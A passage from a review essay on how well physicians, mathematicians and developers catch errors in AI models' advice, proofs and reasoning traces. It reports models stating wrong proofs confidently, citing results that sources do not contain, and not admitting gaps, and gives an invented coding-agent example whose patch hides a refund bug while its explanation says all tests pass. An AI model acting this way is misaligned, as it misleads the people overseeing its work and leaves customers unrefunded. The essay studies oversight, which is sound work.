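| Wrong timing (1 scenario) | How soon a muscle relaxant starts to work and wears off | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| All | | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |

The juniors missed 58 of the 80 errors, or 72.5%. This counts against the inspection view, especially since a milligram is a thousand times a microgram and anaesthesiologists handle such doses every day.

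The juniors' safety scores suggest, though, that they didn't follow all 58 of the errors they missed. Each junior missed an average of 3.6 errors, and each scenario was worth up to 5 points for safety. If every missed error had gone into the final plan and earned a safety score of zero, the assisted juniors could have averaged at most about 82, but they averaged 90. Some may have kept the dose from their own first plan without remarking on R1's mistake, or the scorers may have given partial credit to dangerous plans. The paper doesn't explain how errors were recorded as caught, so 72.5% is best read as an upper estimate of how often the juniors accepted wrong advice.

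Yang and colleagues also report that the juniors adopted 65% of R1's suggestions and modified 35%. These figures add up to 100%, so the juniors rejected no suggestions outright, although the instructions allowed them to. Most of the modifications were small changes to doses for a patient's weight or other illnesses. The juniors were therefore editing R1's plans, and a physician adjusting a dose by 10% may not check whether the unit is right.

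The juniors probably had little time to question R1's reasoning. The assisted group took an average of 33.3 minutes for all 20 scenarios, or about 100 seconds each. In that time, a junior had to write a plan, put the question to R1, wait for the reply, read it and revise the plan. In the critical care study, R1 took a median of 48 seconds to respond. Unless the recorded time left out some of these steps, the juniors can't have read much of R1's reasoning closely. If so, they more likely missed its errors because they checked hastily than because its argument persuaded them.

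It is also unclear what reasoning the juniors could have read. They typed their questions into DeepSeek's website, which can display R1's trace, and asked for a detailed answer in bullet points. But the researchers had written the errors into prepared responses by hand. The paper doesn't explain how these replaced R1's live answers, or whether a trace appeared beside them. If R1's original trace was still visible, it might have contained the correct dose. If the trace was missing only for those five scenarios, an alert junior might have become suspicious.

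#### Why the seniors' results don't show that seniority protects

The paper also gives detection rates for the seniors, who supposedly caught 30 of 32 dosage errors, 29 of 32 missed contraindications and 14 of 16 timing errors. Compared with the juniors' figures, these rates look like strong evidence that experience protects physicians from wrong advice.

But the seniors worked alone and never saw R1's advice, so they had no planted errors to detect. The figures may show how often the seniors' own plans avoided the same mistakes, which measures what they know but not what they would do after reading a confident recommendation to the contrary. In the CORA study, physicians who had already answered correctly still followed wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases.

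The juniors who worked alone would be a better comparison, because they had similar experience to the assisted group. R1's advice caused harm in the five scenarios if these juniors made the same mistakes much less often, and only failed to help if they made them just as often. The paper doesn't report their results for those scenarios separately. A fair test of seniority would randomly assign both seniors and juniors to read the flawed advice.

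### Whether experience or training helps

A study of mammograms came closer to that test. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

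| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the model's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. They may have been better at questioning the advice, or they may have known the right rating more often. The suggestions came without written reasons, so the study can't show whether experts would find a fault in an argument.

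The chest imaging study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues did include written rationales. It had only ten readers, but again those with more expertise accepted wrong suggestions less often. A trial on rare bone and joint diseases, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, is less informative. It found no significant difference in how much the models helped intermediate and senior physicians (P = 0.10), but according to the paper, 42 participants may have been too few to detect one.

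Experience also helps less with diseases that a physician has rarely seen. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested endocrinologists on 82 real cases. For the rarest diseases, the junior specialists were right only 25.6% of the time. Five of them later reviewed their diagnoses using PULSE, a reasoning model that searches the medical literature. They corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initial errors but sometimes adopted wrong advice. Specialists have good reason to consult a model about a rare disease if their first diagnosis is usually wrong, but they then have little basis for rejecting its advice.

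*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its explanation before forming their own judgement. The dermatologists who used CORA and the junior anaesthesiologists all had to answer before seeing the model's advice. Physicians could be easier to mislead in ordinary practice, where the advice may already be on the screen, than these studies suggest.

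#### Physicians with training in AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on the weaknesses of language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

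The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each response came from, scored the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. For the leading diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

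These averages cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the gap in leading diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, so the gap was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

That gap probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because correct advice is likely to have raised the comparison group's scores above what those physicians could have managed alone. A physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have missed out on that help. Because the trial had no unaided group, it can't distinguish physicians who were misled by the advice from those who merely got no benefit from it. The paper's explanation, "automation bias", is therefore plausible but unproven. The mammogram study has the same problem, because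 it compares wrong suggestions with right ones.

The trial also can't show whether the course reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, because every participant had taken it. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make flawed advice harmless. Training alone also left room for improvement in a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that those who also saw warnings about the model's reliability scored 7.6 points higher.

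The evidence that experience helps physicians reject wrong advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that training does. Experienced physicians probably accept less wrong advice, but they still accept a good deal of it, and knowing the answer beforehand may account for much of their advantage. The physicians in the GPT-4o and CORA studies saw recommendations and citations, respectively, but no reasoning trace, so their mistakes are stronger evidence against trusting advice and sources than against reading a trace. Spitzer and colleagues did vary how much explanation physicians saw, though they used explanations that GPT-4 was prompted to write. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning made radiologists better at judging whether the model was right, but their adherence figures support this only when such reasoning is compared with a list of possible diagnoses.

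## Mathematicians judging model reasoning and proofs

A radiologist can compare a model's diagnosis with the scan, but a mathematician who reads a proof often has only the proof. A proof establishes its theorem if every step follows, but if a necessary step fails, the theorem remains unproved by that argument, even if it is true. Mathematicians train for years to check such steps, so the inspection view should be most likely to hold in mathematics.

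Mathematicians have judged both the finished proofs models produce and the models' working, which they see as a reasoning trace, a summary or an explanation given on request. Their reports on the working are mostly impressions, but several projects have graded finished proofs systematically.

### Reading the working

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of 350 problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. Each problem has a short answer, such as a whole number, and a model's score depends only on whether its answers are correct, not on the reasoning behind them.

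In 2025 Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote in an online comment that he had the reasoning traces from a high-scoring run of OpenAI's o3-mini. He described them as extremely long and thought the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracking. He was asking the people who wrote the problems what they thought of the traces.

This favourable account of real traces comes from an expert, but it is one person's impression. A model that catches its own errors also fills its trace with statements it later withdraws, and a reader has to keep track of which ones still apply. Self-correction may therefore help the model more than it helps someone checking the trace.

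In May 2025 Epoch brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, offering $7,500 for each success. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how Ken Ono, a number theorist, watched the model work on a problem he considered suitable for a PhD. The model searched the literature, tried a simpler version first and solved the problem correctly in about ten minutes. Another participant, Yang Hui He, thought o4-mini had "mastered proof by intimidation" because it stated everything so confidently, and he worried that people would trust it too much.

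He's remark is testimony, and the article does not report how many wrong answers people believed. The participants were also hard to fool because they were writing problems they could solve themselves. A mathematician who asks a model about an unsolved problem has no known solution to check the answer against.

#### Two models and four mathematicians

Epoch AI later asked professional mathematicians to try two newer models on their own research questions. The models' developers, xAI and Google, paid for the work, and Epoch kept editorial control. In Epoch's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Bartosz Naskręcki reported that Grok 4 could produce very convincing but wrong proofs, which can seriously sidetrack a working mathematician. When he pressed it to justify a conclusion, its reasoning was often "full of gaps". Greta Panova agreed, and added that people are often more upfront than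 the model when they don't have a correct answer. She also criticized the model for "proofs by intimidation".

These reports support part of the persuasion view, because two experts found wrong arguments convincing enough to waste their time. But both could describe only the wrong proofs they had caught, so their accounts can't show how many they missed or whether a less experienced reader would have missed more.

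For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, two mathematicians tested Google's model. Paata Ivanisvili discussed eight problems from his research with it. In six of the discussions, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result, and he concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. But he also thought that in several tests it found the real difficulty in an argument "without drifting into confident nonsense". Dan Romik found its references accurate. When he asked it to look for errors in a graduate textbook he had written, many of its objections were spurious, but it found a real logical error in his commentary on a proof.

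None of the four is reported to have seen a raw trace. Google hid Deep Think's chain of thought, though some of the model's answers refer to it. In a few of these, the model apparently began writing up an argument it had accepted in its hidden reasoning, then found that a step failed. Readers of those answers would learn of the gap, but someone who read only the hidden reasoning might have believed the argument.

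#### Right answers with broken arguments

Epoch gave both models a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In it, Turbo the snail must cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the start, but he remembers where it was. Solvers must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can cross.

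Deep Think gave the correct answer, three, in four of ten tries, each time with a faulty argument. It sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns to find their monsters, then argued that a third attempt must succeed. That is true if the two monsters are at least two rows apart, because Turbo can pass between them, but he can't if they are on diagonally touching squares. Grok 4 sometimes reached three with the same faulty strategy.

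A patient reader with squared paper could find this gap without training in mathematics. A professional who already knew that the answer was three might accept the argument without noticing the gap. Although knowing the answer helps readers catch wrong answers, it can also lead them to overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right.

Readers needed no expertise to spot another mistake. In a summary of its reasoning on a primary-school word problem, Grok 4 defined "dozen" correctly on one line and incorrectly on the next. The mistake was as plain as the one in the trace where R1 chose one exam option and then gave the letter of another.

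### Marking competition proofs

People who grade finished proofs usually have more to go on than people who read a model's reasoning, such as a reference solution and an agreed marking scale. In 2025 expert graders marked several reasoning models' solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. No model got more than 30% of the marks, and most got less than 5%.

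Later that year xAI reported 62% for Grok 4 Heavy on the same competition, using its own graders. Epoch's reviewer read some of the top-rated solutions and judged one of them more harshly. The problem was to prove that whole cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone is satisfied. The model turned this into a geometry problem and misapplied a theorem, so it proved only the easier result that a fair division exists if the cupcakes can be cut into pieces. The reviewer didn't see how to repair the proof. Someone who checked only whether the argument reached a fair division would have missed the error.

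*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely graders agree. Five experts with experience of the Putnam competition or national olympiads marked 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a later version of R1. They used the olympiads' scale of 0 to 7 and practised together first to align their standards. For the 41% of proofs marked by more than one expert, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

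The other 12.5% differed by at least two points, which on this scale can separate a nearly complete proof from one with a serious gap. The agreement may also look better than it was, because graders easily agree about a hopeless attempt and many of these proofs were poor. Average scores ran from 1.3 in the hardest competition to 3.1 in the easiest.

### A thousand hours of marking

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics rather than competition problems. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten subjects, mostly at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. The 48 evaluators had all at least taken PhD-level courses and were matched to problems in their own fields. They marked where each error occurred and justified their scores. Two evaluators worked independently on each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

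Marking about 1,360 proofs took more than 1,000 hours. That is roughly 45 minutes per proof, or a little over 20 minutes per reading if two people read each one. The junior anaesthesiologists who missed most of the errors planted in R1's advice had about 100 seconds per case, so it is hard to attribute the mathematicians' better results to their expertise alone.

Evaluators passed a proof if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed small gaps in the explanation but not in the logic. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 86.4% of the time and GPT-5 Pro 76.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about differential equations, where proofs often follow a known recipe, but on only 27.3% of problems in combinatorics, where the solver often has to invent an object or a counterexample.

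### Refereeing research proofs

The most careful grading so far comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions the mathematicians have found but not yet published. According to Nature, its second batch was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were academic programs that call such models many times: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA and Momus from Princeton.

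The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 specialists. The specialists met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and wrote reports like a journal referee's. An editorial board then combined the reports into a single verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
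| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor from major revisions. The organisers told them to imagine that a specialist had fixed the error, and to call the revision minor if they would not need to check the fix. Correct mathematics had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however bad the writing or citations.

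If all 30 referees worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of specialist time. Some proofs were still hard to check. One referee called a correct proof about lattices technically "essentially flawless", but complained that its arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that they were difficult to check line by line. Fluent writing can make a proof hard to inspect, but a correct proof can also discourage readers by not explaining why its steps are there.

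### A false lemma in an orderly proof

One of the rejected solutions shows how little a reader may learn from checking most of a proof. The problem was in probability and can be illustrated with an invented example, in which a company's shareholders vote on a proposal and each independently votes yes with probability p. The task is to find every value of p for which, however the shares are divided, the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the company with probability at least p.

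Some values are easy to rule out. Suppose p is 0.4 and three people hold a third of the shares each. The yes votes need at least two of the three, which happens with probability

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352$$

This is less than 0.4, so the property fails. The same three shareholders rule out every value between 1/3 and 1/2. Two equal shareholders rule out every value between 1/2 and 1, because both must vote yes, and p² is less than p.

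UCLA's Moonshot produced a solution with the following outline:

1. The property fails for every p between 1/3 and 1/2 and between 1/2 and 1. The proof of this was correct.
2. It holds when p is 1/2 or 1. This was also correct.
3. For p up to 1/3, a comparison theorem relates unequal shareholdings to simpler ones. The theorem was false.
4. An estimate handles the simpler case. The solution attributed it to published work, but it doesn't seem to appear there.
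5. The property therefore holds for every p up to 1/3. This remained unproved.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound, and step 5 would follow if steps 3 and 4 were true. The solution cites a source for the comparison theorem, but the source doesn't seem to contain it. All three referees rejected the solution, and their reviews include an explicit counterexample to the theorem.

The referees could have had another reason to doubt the proof before reading it. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, had proved the property only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and only partly resolved. They suspect that the property holds for p up to 1/3, but that proving this may be about as hard as proving the whole conjecture. A specialist who knew this would be suspicious of a short proof that covered the full range, but a student would not. The final answer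 would not reveal the error, because it may well be true.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a similar attempt using two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. The referees pointed out that a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would amount to a form of another open conjecture, so the model had in effect cited a solution to an unsolved problem.

### How specialists found the faults

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed from the referees' reports that the systems tended to write out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". One solution about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra, covered the easy material at length but had only a vague paragraph in place of the crucial proof.

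A casual reader is likely to miss a single false step in a long proof. If one of 40 steps is false and a reader checks ten at random, the reader has a one in four chance of finding it. A specialist who knows where such proofs usually go wrong can check those steps first. Expertise may therefore help more by showing readers where to look than by making each check more accurate.

In at least eight of the 22 solutions that failed, the system supported a decisive step by citing work that did not establish it. The clearest case was a geometry problem set by Larry Guth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof followed trivially, so nobody could have found the fault by checking the logic, but all three referees identified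 it.

In a subtler case, the problem asked whether a randomly fluctuating system could have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding "everywhere" when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with possible exceptions that have probability zero. Those exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors said a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

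These catches fit both the inspection view and the outside-check view, because the referees found the faults by reading but needed the cited papers, or a good memory of them, to confirm what they had found. The mathematicians handled misleading citations better than the physicians who used CORA, but they also had far more time and a duty to look for faults.

Specialists also noticed copying that checking the logic would not reveal. Richard Schwartz set a problem about paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting a proof he had published. Some of the solutions reused his terms and labels. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited two older papers but not his. The mathematics was correct, and a reader from another field would probably have credited the model with the ideas.

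#### What the referees knew in advance

Several referees compared the solutions with the author's own, so they apparently knew what a correct argument looked like. This made some solutions easy to reject. For example, Momus tried to prove a negative answer to a question in computability theory, and a referee who knew the answer was positive could be sure there was a mistake before finding it. Moëll and colleagues' clinician had the same advantage with R1's seven wrong answers, but someone who consults a model about an open problem does not have it.

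One solution gives better evidence of what referees can do without a reference proof to follow. On the problem about long-run distributions, ProofCouncil took a different approach from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees judged its solution essentially flawless, and they could not have done so by matching its steps to the human proof.

#### Admitting a gap

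At least five of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which helped the referees. Three of these came from Momus, whose team reported technical faults in the run and said that its software had inserted disclaimers into some outputs. A fourth, from ProofCouncil, made real progress on Guth's problem and was clearly marked as not proving the result.

The editors mention no such admission in their summaries of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures. The prompt for that system, which OpenAI supplied, included the instruction to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model cannot report failure without violating this instruction. Panova complained that people are more upfront than models. The way people prompt models may be part of the reason, but nobody ran the same problems with a prompt that invited the model to admit a gap.

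### Disagreement between experts

These projects judge models by referees' verdicts, so it matters how often the referees disagree. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *RMA*. They had mathematicians grade solutions to First Proof's first ten problems from their own research system, also called RMA, and from other systems. At least three experts independently judged the solutions to each problem, without knowing which system had written each one, and were told to disregard style and length. A solution counted as correct or incorrect only if all the experts gave it that label. Otherwise it counted as inconclusive.

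| Source of the solutions | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (six solutions) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's submissions | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The experts nearly always agreed about the weaker systems, where one of 30 verdicts was inconclusive, compared with six of 26 for the three stronger systems. Experts can apparently recognise a bad proof easily, but they find it harder to agree on whether a good-looking one is complete. Mathematicians need to know whether a proof is complete when deciding whether to build on a model's result.

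The rule also makes "correct" hard to earn. Suppose each of three experts wrongly doubts a correct proof 10% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$$

A wrong proof, by contrast, passes only if all three experts miss the error. If each has a 20% chance of missing it, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This assumes that they miss errors independently. Several experts will probably miss the same subtle error, so the real risk is higher.

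#### Two panels on the second batch

Zhao and colleagues also had a panel grade the second batch, and their results can be compared with those of First Proof's own referees. Both groups passed a solution if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Passed by First Proof's referees | Passed by Zhao and colleagues' panel |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
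| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Zhao and colleagues list the same costs for these systems as First Proof does, to the dollar, which suggests that both panels read largely the same solutions. ProofCouncil is a partial exception, because a technical fault stopped it from answering one problem in First Proof's run. The second panel passed two fewer solutions from each of Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

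The panels may have disagreed about the mathematics or treated bad citations differently. First Proof's referees could not fail a correct proof for leaving out its sources, and several solutions passed despite serious omissions of this kind. The second panel's instructions allowed for small citation corrections but did not guarantee that a correct proof with missing sources would pass. A report that experts approved a model's proof means little unless it includes the rule they used.

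The second panel passed eight of RMA's ten solutions, more than it passed for any other system. Zhao and colleagues, who developed RMA, recruited and paid the panel, so the blinding is very important to this result.

First Proof's referees also disagreed among themselves. They agreed on where the gap was in one matroid solution, but debated whether it was serious enough to reject the solution or only to ask for major revisions. ProofCouncil had presented a key step as a known fact, citing one source that covered only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time on how to prove it.

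### When the grader is a model

Language models have also graded these proofs, generally more leniently than people. In QEDBench, human evaluators passed 67.7% of proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. On the scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on average. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that such models sometimes give credit for persuasive but logically unsound writing.

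Ma and colleagues found that AI models graded proofs more accurately when told what to look for. With only general instructions, R1 scored proofs 2.6 points too high on a seven-point scale, and o3 scored them 0.9 points too high. Giving R1 a correct reference solution reduced its excess only to 2.5 points, while a marking scheme for the particular problem reduced it to 0.4. R1 apparently had trouble finding where a proof departed from a correct one, but could check whether specific steps were present.

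The comparison can't establish that experts resist arguments that fool models, because the researchers treated the experts' scores as the truth. If a flawed proof had fooled both the experts and a model, the researchers would have counted it as a success for both. The experts in Ma and colleagues' study also used the same kind of marking scheme, which a model had drafted, so some of the improvement may reflect shared rules more than better mathematics.

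### Mathematics in late 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date, and the models in First Proof's second batch now have successors. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026. Mathematicians have also started to use such models widely. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% by August, when 6% of new preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

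Better models make it safer to accept a proof, even if readers become no better at finding errors. Suppose a mathematician accepts every correct proof and catches 80% of wrong ones. If 56% of a model's proofs are wrong, as in First Proof's second batch, about 20% of those the mathematician accepts will be wrong. If only 10% are wrong, that share falls to about 2%, and the mathematician's judgement would seem to have improved even though it was the same.

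That assumes mathematicians keep reading as carefully when errors become rare, which none of these projects tested. The referees and graders knew they were looking for faults, and they spent between 20 minutes and several hours on each proof. Their results are good evidence that specialists can find serious errors in persuasive mathematics, including some that a non-specialist would probably miss, but much weaker evidence that a mathematician would notice such errors when skimming a model's lemma to use in another proof. Software can do some of the line-by-line checking, but most of the proofs in these studies were written in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to check them.

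## Software developers reviewing and debugging with a model's reasoning in view

A developer who doubts a model's program can run it, which makes software easier to check than most proofs or diagnoses. But a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing, and then someone has to notice the mistake by reading the code or the model's account of it. Developers get many of these accounts from coding agents, language models that can search and edit a project's files and run commands.

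### What a developer can see

Suppose a shop's refund program crashes for some orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The program looks up the person who paid and sends the money back:

```python
def refund(order):
    payer = find_payer(order.payer_id)
    send_money(payer.account, order.amount)
```

Some orders have no payer ID, so the lookup finds nobody and the last line fails. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) describes a similar bug, in which an agent adds a check for missing data and the developer has to confirm that every legitimate request has a payer. In the invented version below, that assumption is false because a recent change to the checkout page stopped saving the ID of customers who buy without an account.

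| What the developer can see | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Find where refunds crash, handle the missing payer, run the tests. |
| Reasoning trace | payer is None here. Why would a paid order have no payer? Checkout always saves the ID, so this must be an old test record. Skip it and the crash goes away. |
| Tool calls | Opens refund.py. Edits refund.py. Runs the refund tests: 14 passed. |
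| Code change (the "diff") | Two new lines before the money is sent: `if payer is None:` and `return` |
| Closing explanation | Refunds no longer crash when payer data is missing. All tests pass. |

The diagnosis is plausible, and everything in the closing explanation is true. But the program now stops silently when it reaches one of these orders, so the customer gets no refund and the developer gets no error message. The patch leaves the cause in place and makes the bug harder to find. A proper fix would make checkout save the ID again and repair the orders that had lost it.

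The trace contains the false assumption about checkout, and the tool calls show that the agent never opened the checkout code to check it. An experienced developer might spot the problem from the diff alone, because a refund function that returns without sending money looks wrong. Someone who read only the closing explanation would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Real explanations can also identify the wrong fault. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) shows a patch from ThinkRepair, a tool that fixes bugs with a language model. The faulty function checks whether one text contains another, ignoring capital letters. The patch added a second comparison in lower case, but the explanation attributed the bug to a stack overflow, which usually happens when function calls nest too deeply. An extra comparison wouldn't fix a stack overflow, so a developer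 who read both the patch and the explanation could see that they didn't match.

The trace can add more when the diff looks harmless. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a position paper, imagines an agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, although the project's rules require all such queries to go through one module. The code passes its tests, but the agent's reasoning shows that it chose the direct query for speed. The paper argues that the change would look harmless in a diff, which would show the new query but not the reason for it. A reviewer who knew the rule could still object to the query itself, so the reasoning would mainly help a reviewer who had forgotten the rule or was reading quickly.

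Developers can rarely read the whole raw record of a failed run. According to *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), it often fills hundreds of lines and mixes reasoning, tool calls and error messages.

Researchers have studied different parts of this output, often without a reasoning trace. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) recorded what developers looked at while an agent worked on real problems. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) observed four engineers using an agent called Cline. Some of the same researchers then asked a larger group about the reasoning that agents display, in *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026). Two experiments put short explanations next to code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) used correct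 recommendations, while *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) included wrong output. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed raw traces, but mostly used language models to judge them.

| Study | Who read the output | What they read | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 19 developers | Tool calls, diffs and closing explanations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (no reasoning training) |
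| Catalan and colleagues, observation | 4 engineers | Plan, live output and finished script | Not stated |
| Catalan and colleagues, survey | 36 engineers and students | A "chain-of-thought message", either a trace or a summary | Not stated |
| Gao and colleagues | 34 programmers | Diffs with prompted explanations | GPT-4o |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Code with prompted comments | Mainly GPT-3.5 |
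| Yin and colleagues | 3 language models, and 2 people for unclear cases | Reasoning traces | R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs |

### What developers read

The 19 developers in the study by Kumar and colleagues worked at Microsoft and used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They chose problems from open-source projects they had already contributed to, and sent the agent 269 prompts while working on 33 of those problems.

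The developers followed the agent's steps live for 84% of prompts. When a response included code changes, they then checked the diff 67% of the time and the closing explanation 31% of the time. They rarely relied on the explanation alone (8%). In a questionnaire afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations as the least important of eight features.

This order of priorities is sensible, because the diff will run and the explanation only describes it. A developer with these habits would probably notice the two lines added to the refund program. The three participants who had used Cursor before read explanations even less often, after 18% of responses with code changes compared with 35% for the others, but they still solved three of their four problems.

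The participants rejected changes outright only 10% of the time, but about half of their requests for code asked the agent to refine something it had already written, so they were not simply accepting its work. Explanations sometimes lowered their trust. Several became wary when the agent contradicted its own earlier explanation of a fix, and one lost confidence because the agent would undo a change as soon as anyone said the change was wrong.

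The study can't show how many bad patches the developers accepted, because Kumar and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the developer was satisfied with the patch. That happened in 16 of the 29 cases left after they excluded four that participants had dropped for outside reasons. A developer who wrongly accepted the refund patch would have counted as a success. The 84% is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because a researcher was on the call and had asked the participants to think aloud.

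Catalan and colleagues saw less reading among their four engineers, who worked for a software company in the Philippines. Each asked Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four paid close attention to the request, and three read Cline's plan carefully. Once Cline started writing and running code, two of them looked away from the screen. Another saw the results and said, "I'm not reading all of that". The engineers mostly judged the script by whether it produced the right Excel file. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions it contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

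A study of four people on one task can show that attention sometimes falls this way, but not how often. Each engineer had a different level of experience, so the study can't separate the effects of experience from individual habits. The task also gave them little reason to read the code, since they could look at the Excel file instead. And a developer can review a script properly without remembering how many functions it has. The same engineers might review code for a payment system far more carefully.

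The later survey is somewhat better evidence of a general habit, although it relies on self-reports. Catalan and colleagues surveyed 26 professionals and 10 students and interviewed four of the professionals. Respondents valued the reasoning messages for transparency and for finding errors, but complained that they were long, repetitive or full of unfamiliar jargon. Some said the agent seemed to be talking to itself. One engineer with more than ten years of experience considered the messages a nuisance when the output was correct but important when it contained errors.

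Reading the trace only after something fails is a reasonable way to investigate a known failure, but it doesn't catch a wrong answer that looks right. The refund patch stopped the crash and passed the tests, so an engineer with this habit would never open the trace that contains the false assumption.

Developers differ in how thoroughly they check agents' work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking the work rather than reviewing all of it. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) cites a study in which researchers observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 others. Those developers planned carefully before prompting an agent and reviewed each change it made to the code, which is different from reading its reasoning.

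### Flawed reasoning in R1's coding traces

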